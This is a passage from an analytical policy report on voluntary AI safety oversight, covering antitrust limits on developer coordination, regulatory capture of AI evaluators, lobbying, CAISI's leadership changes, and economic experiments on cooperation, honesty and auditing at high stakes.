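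Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

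Companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to limit how much of it they provide. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as the Justice Department's business review letters, which state whether the department would challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they were working on an update in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). An official statement from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it does not settle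 whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Jointly punishing a defector would be riskier still. If the cooperating developers agreed to deny a defector computing power, data or access to their models, courts would treat this joint refusal to deal as a group boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose dress designers had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs and had set up tribunals to judge offenders. The Court found the boycott unlawful even though the designers believed they were stopping theft. Judges have since become more willing to consider the reasons for some joint refusals, but a boycott by companies that control most of frontier AI development would be hard to defend.

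When one developer defects, each of the others may lawfully respond on its own by ending its restraint, publicising the breach or refusing to work with the defector. Punishment in the repeated game requires only that each firm decide separately to stop cooperating. This penalty is unattractive for AI safety because developers would respond to one company's skipped tests by skipping their own.

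## Regulatory capture theory applied to AI oversight

The threat of a law works only if a government decides for itself whether to pass one, but companies can influence both the government and the people who test their products. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A developer that finds cooperation too burdensome can therefore keep its promise to cooperate while influencing its overseer to ask for less.

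### How the theory developed

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. Economists had commonly assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler named four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because new firms enter the industry to share it. He used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, to a direct subsidy.

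Stigler's main test in the first half of the paper concerned trucks, which competed with railroads. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result only partly supports his theory, because protecting weak roads from heavy trucks is a legitimate public reason for a weight limit.

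Later scholars have been more cautious. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in Stigler's paper. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now nearly equate the paper with the idea. The economist Sam Peltzman keeps Stigler's insight but allows that a rule can protect the public and still favour big firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include drug approval and the American bank rules of 2010, whose costs large companies could bear more easily than small ones.

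*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) models a regulatory agency separately from the legislature that relies on its reports. The regulated firm knows its own costs, and the agency sometimes learns them. If the agency learns that costs are low, the firm wants it to report that it learned nothing, because the legislature will then pay the firm too much. The firm can share this gain with the agency's staff, for example by offering them jobs later.

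Suppose the firm gains 10 from a false report, and half of any reward it offers the regulator's staff is lost because favours are worth less to them than cash. The staff can then get up to 5 for hiding what they know, so the legislature must make honesty worth at least 5 to them. If the firm's gain rises to 150, honesty has to be worth 75, but public salaries don't rise that much. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the legislature should instead reduce what the firm can gain from a friendly report, for example by reimbursing its actual costs rather than paying a fixed price. The firm then has less reason to hide low costs, but also less reason to cut them.

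For AI oversight, reducing the stakes would mean letting less depend on any one test. That would protect the testers' honesty but make testing less useful as a check on release.

In this model, a group's power also depends on how much the industry knows that the legislature doesn't. The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* adds that influence does not simply go to whoever would pay most for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, where the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask for it, and the people best able to supply it often work for the companies.

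Capture theory is flexible enough to make any disappointing policy look like capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposes a standard of proof meant to prevent this. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Carpenter added the idea of corrosive capture, in which an industry seeks weaker rules instead of rules that keep rivals out.

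Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tested capture theory in a 1992 study of the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors. The study distinguished three attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. These did not form a single trait, so an inspector could sympathise with a home's manager and still be strict. The revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, had only modest effects. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a type of person. The inspectors worked under a public law in a care industry, so the result may not carry over to AI, but it is a good reason not to infer capture from someone's employment history alone.

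### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator who tests a model under a voluntary agreement usually has no right to return if the developer disliked the last report, whereas a nursing-home inspector can enter a home regardless of the owner's opinion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work. Developers therefore largely control who does the testing, what it covers, how the results are interpreted and what is published. Some have reportedly limited testers' access to information about a model or given them very little time.

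The most familiar problem is that evaluators may be paid by the companies they evaluate. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. But losing access can matter as much to an evaluator as losing a fee, because without access to new models it has nothing to evaluate and its staff may lose their expertise.

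Suppose an evaluator values publishing a damaging result at 3 and each later quarter of access to the developer's models at 1. If it counts next quarter's access at 80% of today's, all its future access is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the developer would withdraw access with probability q, publishing costs the evaluator 4q. It publishes if

4q < 3

so it keeps quiet once the chance of losing access exceeds 75%. At a 50% chance, publishing costs 2 and the evaluator goes ahead. If the product becomes so valuable that the chance rises to 90%, the cost is 3.6 and it stays silent. The developer need not threaten anyone, since the evaluator can work this out alone. An inspector with a legal right of entry faces a q of zero whatever the product is worth.

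An evaluator also risks less when it tests more developers. If it tests five equally and would lose only the one it offended, it risks 0.8 instead of 4, so in this example it always publishes. A government institute is safer still if shutting it out would draw legislators' attention to the developer. Small private evaluators with one or two large clients are the most exposed.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that control over resources limits evaluators' independence. It examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, looking at who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. The study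 relied on public documents and a small sample, so it could not observe whether anyone softened a finding. It does cite earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid results that might lose them future access.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should get better access. But Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing have already begun, and they fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal. Embedded evaluators may also start to see the companies' staff as colleagues, although the nursing-home study suggests that sympathy doesn't necessarily lead to leniency.

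Voluntary arrangements also make capture harder to prove. When an agency weakens a public rule, outsiders can compare the old text with the new and often read what companies said about it. They may have no public baseline if a developer and an evaluator narrow a test in a private contract, and may never learn that anything changed.

### Why higher stakes buy more influence

Economists often model lobbying as a contest. Suppose a developer spends x on influence and public-interest groups spend y, and the developer gets the weak rule it wants with probability x/(x + y). If the weak rule is worth V to the developer, it chooses x to make

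V × x/(x + y) − x

as large as possible. The answer is x = √(Vy) − y, provided that V is greater than y.

If the groups spend 1 and the weak rule is worth 4 to the developer, the developer spends 1 and has a 50% chance of winning. If the rule's value rises fifteenfold to 60, roughly matching the growth in Anthropic's weekly revenue since 2025, the developer spends about 6.7 and wins about 87% of the time, even though the groups' position and budget haven't changed.

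If the groups also valued the outcome at 60 and could pay for a full response, each side would spend 15 and the chance would return to 50%. Higher stakes would make both sides spend much more without changing either side's chance of winning. But the groups can seldom raise enough money to keep up, because the benefit of a good rule is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to contribute. Stigler made a similar point about voters, who would find it too burdensome to decide every specific issue directly.

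Incomplete figures on lobbying spending suggest rapid growth from a low base. According to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI's federal lobbying disclosures total about $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024.

Election spending is much larger. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists $250 million from Elon Musk to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple, though press reports at the time described the $1 million gifts as donations to Trump's inauguration. Musk had many interests besides AI, so only part of his spending can count as AI money. A newer super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums,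 has a more direct interest in AI. According to the paper, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed it with pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

AI money also goes to the other side. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about two and a half hours of sales at the company's third-quarter revenue. Influence still costs a leading developer far less than a delayed model would, so spending on it has a lot of room to grow if it rises with the stakes, as the contest model predicts.

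### What experts and news reports reveal

Wei and colleagues studied the channels through which this influence works. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

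| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
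| Status | 7 | Encouraging officials to defer to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and media events |

Voluntary commitments can set the agenda for regulation. One expert thought that announcements such as Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in effect shaped the debate over regulation, because legislators who start from a company's framework may never consider whether a different one would be better. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be useful.

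Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The sample was small and not random, and what these informed people believed may differ from what changed officials' decisions. The interviews also took place before the large increase in AI revenue.

Birhane and colleagues, who describe capture as an emergency, tried to count instances of it in the news. They built a list of 27 mechanisms, applied it to 100 articles and found 249 instances. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers selected articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles they had collected themselves, but in only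 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found by a systematic search.

Birhane and colleagues define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Their definition includes, for instance, companies ignoring privacy or copyright law, which may be unlawful without influencing any regulator. They acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. The study is useful mainly as a catalogue of methods and the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

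The articles included ten revolving-door cases, six American, three British and one French. The French case was Cédric O, a former digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Experts told Wei and colleagues that he then lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral. His case meets more of the Carpenter and Moss standard than most, because it links a person, a company, a specific rule and an attempt to change that rule.

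Staff also move from companies into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior White House adviser hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These ties justify a closer look, but people may join such nonprofits and support such policies because they worry about AI. Showing capture would require evidence that Anthropic or its investor acted to change a decision.

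### Weaker rules, or rules that hurt small rivals

Some critics accuse AI developers of wanting little oversight, and others accuse the leading developers of wanting strict oversight because smaller rivals could not afford it. Both accusations can be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times.

The accusation that companies weaken oversight has the better evidence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues add that many companies support rules in public but are much less supportive in private. Experts also described companies trying to raise the computing threshold at which the EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply. Birhane and colleagues report that the drafters of a European code of practice, with industry taking part, weakened it at each stage until its human rights protections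 were optional. This evidence comes close to meeting the Carpenter and Moss standard, because comparing the drafts shows what changed. It is harder to show how much of the change companies caused, because European governments also wanted lighter rules to attract investment.

The case for regulatory capture is weaker in Washington. AI companies have spent money against regulation, but the United States had no comprehensive AI law for them to weaken. President Trump also has his own reasons for opposing one, and an industry can get what it wants from politicians who already agree with it without having captured them.

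The accusation about smaller rivals follows Stigler more closely. Suppose a law makes every developer pay $5 million a year for an audit. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. The law would give Anthropic an advantage even if Anthropic had never lobbied for it, which is why the Carpenter and Moss standard includes intent as well as effect.

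Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought that developers were not trying to build such barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully, a reason that has disappeared since 2024. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, nevertheless finds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers, schools and media companies, may want to steer AI regulation to protect themselves.

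Stigler himself noticed that rules often favour small firms over the biggest ones, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%.

Recent AI legislation also applies only to large developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Under a bipartisan federal bill, licensed verifiers would assess large frontier developers every six months. Start-ups would not face the same cost, so these measures are poor tools for keeping them out of the market.

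California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Both laws place almost no burden on developers, so a developer's support for them would be little evidence of how it would behave if an audit threatened a release. Support for the Illinois law would be stronger evidence, since that law can force a developer to show its work to someone it would prefer to keep out.

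Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, an earlier California law, is similarly hard to interpret. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did. One expert interviewed in 2024 suggested that big companies may like to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to match them. That would be self-interested, but it could also be good for the public if the practices are sound. Under the Carpenter and Moss standard, Anthropic's support counts as capture only if it made the law worse than it would otherwise have been.

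Proposals to restrict competitors directly are more suspicious. By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering ways to restrict Chinese open models, which anyone can download. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that regulation should address security risks instead of shielding American companies from foreign competition. Officials may have real security concerns, but a ban would also remove cheap rivals to closed models. The companies' request for an antitrust exemption raised the same suspicion that they wanted protection from competition. Officials resisted the request, so the episode shows an attempt to win favourable treatment but no change in policy.

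### Capture by industry and control by politicians

CAISI's troubles look like regulatory capture at first sight. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Bills to write it into law have not passed, so it still has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A later administration could change its work or close it without Congress's approval. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

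Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left the director's post after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. A Commerce Department official gave a vaguer explanation, telling The Daily Signal that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through onboarding (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

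His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that this was the second departure within three months. NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason for Fall's exit, and that the White House had left CAISI out of a new programme to coordinate reports of AI-related security flaws.

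By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials might now soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

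An agency that stops publishing its findings has plausibly moved away from the public interest. But the Carpenter and Moss standard also requires industry to have caused the change, and the evidence so far suggests another cause. All the leading American developers had agreed to give CAISI early access, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Companies may still have lobbied in private for less publicity. But a White House that removes a director over his former employer and brings staff closer to its own offices is exercising political control, which can harm an evaluator's independence without industry's help.

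Burns's removal is also hard to fit into a simple revolving-door story. Having a developer's former employee run the body that tests its models is a standard warning sign, but he had sold his stake in the company, few people without industry experience know how to test frontier models, and the nursing-home study found that this kind of career had only modest effects. Excluding everyone with such a background would protect the centre from one kind of influence but make it depend more on the companies for expertise, and that dependence is the source of the companies' power in Laffont and Tirole's model.

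Political control also changes what a developer gives up by cooperating. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the government imposed export controls in June that led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline. The White House said Anthropic had given an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. Nearly three weeks later the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions, saying the company had dealt with the government's security concerns.

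A developer in that position might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an office that reports to the White House, since the government could use a bad test result against it in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic nevertheless renewed its agreement with CAISI in May, while two lawsuits over the Pentagon dispute were unresolved. It may have valued the testing, or it may have judged that refusing would make matters worse. In the second case, the renewal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's fear of the government than of its willingness to accept oversight.

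## Experiments on cooperation, honesty and auditing when money is at stake

Motives are easier to study in an experiment than in a case like Anthropic's renewed testing agreement, because experimenters can change how much money a choice is worth while keeping everything else the same. The economic models assume that people respond to money, and experiments can measure how strongly. However, nearly all the subjects are individuals, and most play for small sums.

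### Cooperation as the prize grows

The largest stakes come from television. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, since a finalist who cares only about money never does worse by stealing. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes in *Split or Steal?*. Chance largely determined the size of the jackpots, so the amount at stake had little to do with who was playing. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the median was £4,300, about eleven weeks' pay for a typical British worker at the time.

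Overall, 53% of the finalists chose to split. The rate was 73% when the jackpot was £500 or less and about 45% for larger sums, and the data are consistent with no further decline above £1,500. Nearly half the players still cooperated when the jackpot exceeded a year's pay.

Van den Assem and colleagues think the finalists saw £500 as small because they had just learned how much larger the jackpot could have been. Most people would not consider that sum trivial, and few laboratory experiments offer as much. In the early episodes, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect faded in later episodes, probably because contestants had learned from watching the show what a normal jackpot was.

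A developer's sense of what is expensive may shift in the same way. A loss of $35 million was about 40% of Anthropic's average weekly revenue in 2025 but is less than 3% of its weekly revenue now. Growth could therefore make cooperation easier when the cost doesn't rise with revenue, as with staff time. The cost of a lost lead does rise with revenue.

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, analysed the same show and also found less cooperation at higher stakes, in both absolute and relative terms. On a similar American show, though, with average stakes of about $3,500, the amount made practically no difference, and on a Dutch one cooperation rose with the stakes. Contestants on such shows often build the jackpot by answering trivia questions, so those playing for larger jackpots may differ from those playing for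 smaller ones. But most laboratory and field experiments, some with stakes of several months' wages, also found that the size of the stakes had no effect.

One exception is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People seem less willing to punish a proposer for a low offer by rejecting it when the sum is large and rejection costs them more. That is a bad sign for cooperation that depends on rivals punishing a defector, as in the repeated game.

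*Golden Balls* compared different people at different stakes, whereas *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports on prisoner's dilemmas in which the same people chose at low, medium and high stakes. They also played a single game for 1,000 yen (roughly $10). Among the 151 people who refused to cooperate in the single game, 71.5% cooperated at the low stake, 49% at the medium stake and 24.5% at the high stake. The 40 people who cooperated fully in the single game changed little, with rates of 90%, 90% and 82.5%.

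In the two groups combined, 144 people cooperated at the low stake, and 36 of them, a quarter, were steady cooperators. At the high stake 70 people cooperated, and 33 of them, nearly half, were steady. As in the earlier example of the ten developers, cooperation at a low stake is weak evidence of commitment. Even at the high stake, just over half of the cooperators had refused in the single game.

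People also seem to have chosen the cheap option because they saw it next to more expensive ones. Cooperation in the single game was only 32%, close to the rate at the high stake and far below the rates at the other two stakes. AI developers face a similar choice, and publishing a safety framework may look like a cheap way to behave responsibly when the alternative is to hold back a model.

About half of the finalists on *Golden Balls* explicitly promised to split, and van den Assem and colleagues estimate that making such a promise was associated with being about 31 percentage points more likely to split, although the promises weren't binding. They counted only unambiguous promises, not hints of good intentions. The finding is some support for specific commitments by AI developers, but it is little evidence about vague ones such as Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.

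### Lying and the chance of exposure

Outside testers rely on developers for much of their information, so honesty matters as well as cooperation. Economists often study honesty by having subjects roll a die in private and report the number, knowing that some numbers earn them more than others. The experimenter can't identify individual liars but can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

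Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. They found that people lie surprisingly little, giving up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. If each point on the die paid £1, honest reports would average £3.50 and completely dishonest ones £6, so people who gave up three-quarters of the difference would average about £4.13.

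Paying people more to lie usually doesn't produce more lying in these tasks. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, confirmed this in the standard game, then ran a "mind" game that removed any worry about being exposed as a liar. People lied more in the mind game, and their lying increased with the payment. Fear of exposure had apparently kept many of them honest in the standard game. Without it, they weighed the payment against their discomfort at lying and lied once the payment was large enough. Abeler and colleagues also conclude that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

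A small model shows how exposure and money interact. A person lies if

G > c + qE

where G is the gain from lying, c is the discomfort of doing it, q is the chance of exposure and E is the cost of being exposed. Let c be 10 and E be 200. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the person lies only for a gain above 110, so raising the gain from 15 to 100 changes nothing. If the chance is 5%, the threshold is 20, and the same rise turns an honest person into a liar. Embedded evaluators would help by increasing q, and they would need to increase it further as the money at stake grows.

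Money increases lying when the lie is aimed at another player whose response affects the liar's earnings. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, confirms that these games differ from private reporting tasks in this way. A developer describing its model to an evaluator is closer to a player in such a game, because the evaluator will act on what the developer says. The reassuring results from private die rolls may therefore make AI oversight look more reliable than it is.

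### The auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat field experiment mentioned earlier tested outside scrutiny of real companies. The law there required certain industrial plants to have environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year randomised trial. The researchers changed the audit market for some plants to give auditors a reason to report accurately, and compared these plants with others under the old system.

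Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. With the new incentives, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed a substantially smaller share of plants as compliant. Plants in the reformed system then cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

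Clustering of reports just below the standard can be a sign of false reporting. If ten plants emit between 100 and 300 units against a limit of 150, honest reports will be spread across that range, so a cluster between 140 and 149 is suspicious. Outsiders could look for the same pattern in developers' results on tests for dangerous capabilities. They would have much less evidence, because each developer releases only a few frontier models a year and dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

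Because the Gujarat trial was randomised, it is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused the false reports. It is weaker evidence about voluntary oversight, since the plants could not lawfully decline an audit. If five out of ten AI developers had a serious safety problem, auditors who depended on the developers might report one of the five, while independent auditors with a legal right of entry would report all five. But if audits were voluntary and those five developers turned the independent auditors away, the auditors would report none. The refusals would be a warning only if the public heard about them.

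Plants also had a reason to respond to a truthful report, presumably because a regulator might act on it. An AI developer that does badly in a voluntary audit may face only embarrassment.

The trial changed the auditors' incentives but not the plants' profits, so it did not test whether auditors would stay honest if a clean report became much more valuable.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people to play a game modelled on AI development. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more in each round. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average,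 and players did not know which round would be the last.

The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table gives a player's expected points if both players stuck to one choice throughout, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. The last column shows how often real players chose Unsafe after the first round.

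| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two Safe players do far better than two Unsafe ones, and neither gains by switching to Unsafe for the whole game. But a player who expects an Unsafe rival should choose Unsafe, which then earns an expected 27.2 at 60% risk or 6.8 at 90%, compared with 5.4 for Safe. Each player's best choice depends on what they expect of the other, as in Askell and colleagues' account of safety as a collective action problem. Real players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when both playing Unsafe eliminated almost all their expected earnings.

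Cheating once can be worthwhile even when constant recklessness is not. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum risk, a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins by half a step. The move carries a 10% chance of losing everything, but its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. A developer might reason the same way about skipping the tests for one important release.

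In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for such differences between the groups, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the risk level.

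The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weak. It comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the effect was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

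There is better evidence that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect was much weaker and only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

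The experiment also did not vary the prize, so it can't show whether more money makes people less careful. It can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition either, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risks, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who had no part in the race.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models could recall the rules but were often poor at tracking the state of the race and calculating payoffs, and their choices could change when the game was presented in a different but equivalent way. In larger races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. The researchers call their findings exploratory and don't treat the models as substitutes for people, so the results are weak evidence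 of how executives would behave.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games with companies and governments as the actors. When the race narrowed to two American technology firms, they ignored or minimised safety efforts. This matches what many people fear, but it was observed in a set of games without a comparison group.

### From players to companies

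The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with those in a product launch. The biggest *Golden Balls* jackpot, £100,150 or about $175,000, is roughly 80 seconds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But the median jackpot was worth eleven weeks of a typical worker's pay, while the four-week delay in the earlier hypothetical example would cost Anthropic less than half a week's revenue. If people judge stakes relative to income, the evidence from the show is more relevant than the sums suggest.

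The bigger difference is who decides and whose money it is. A game show finalist who splits gives up her own money, and she chooses once, alone, in front of a national audience. Executives who delay a model give up money that belongs mostly to shareholders, and they may feel that generosity at other people's expense is irresponsible. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to make that choice than most directors have. A company's decision also passes through many people, any of whom might object to a reckless plan or talk the others out of a cautious one. None of the experiments on cooperation and lying described here tested boards or management teams, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

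Companies also deal repeatedly with the same rivals, customers and officials, so they have more reason to protect their reputations than two strangers on a game show do. Outright lying is also riskier for companies because they keep written records, employees can talk to journalists, and investors can sue over false statements. On Kajackaite and Gneezy's account, this fear of exposure should keep most developers from telling plain lies to evaluators even when a lot of money is at stake.

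But a developer can usually mislead without lying, for example by influencing what evaluators test and publish. The lying experiments don't measure this, because a subject reporting a die roll can only give a true number or a false one. Such influence is less likely to be exposed than a false statement, so it is probably where rising stakes would first affect a developer's honesty.

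## The record of voluntary oversight in other industries

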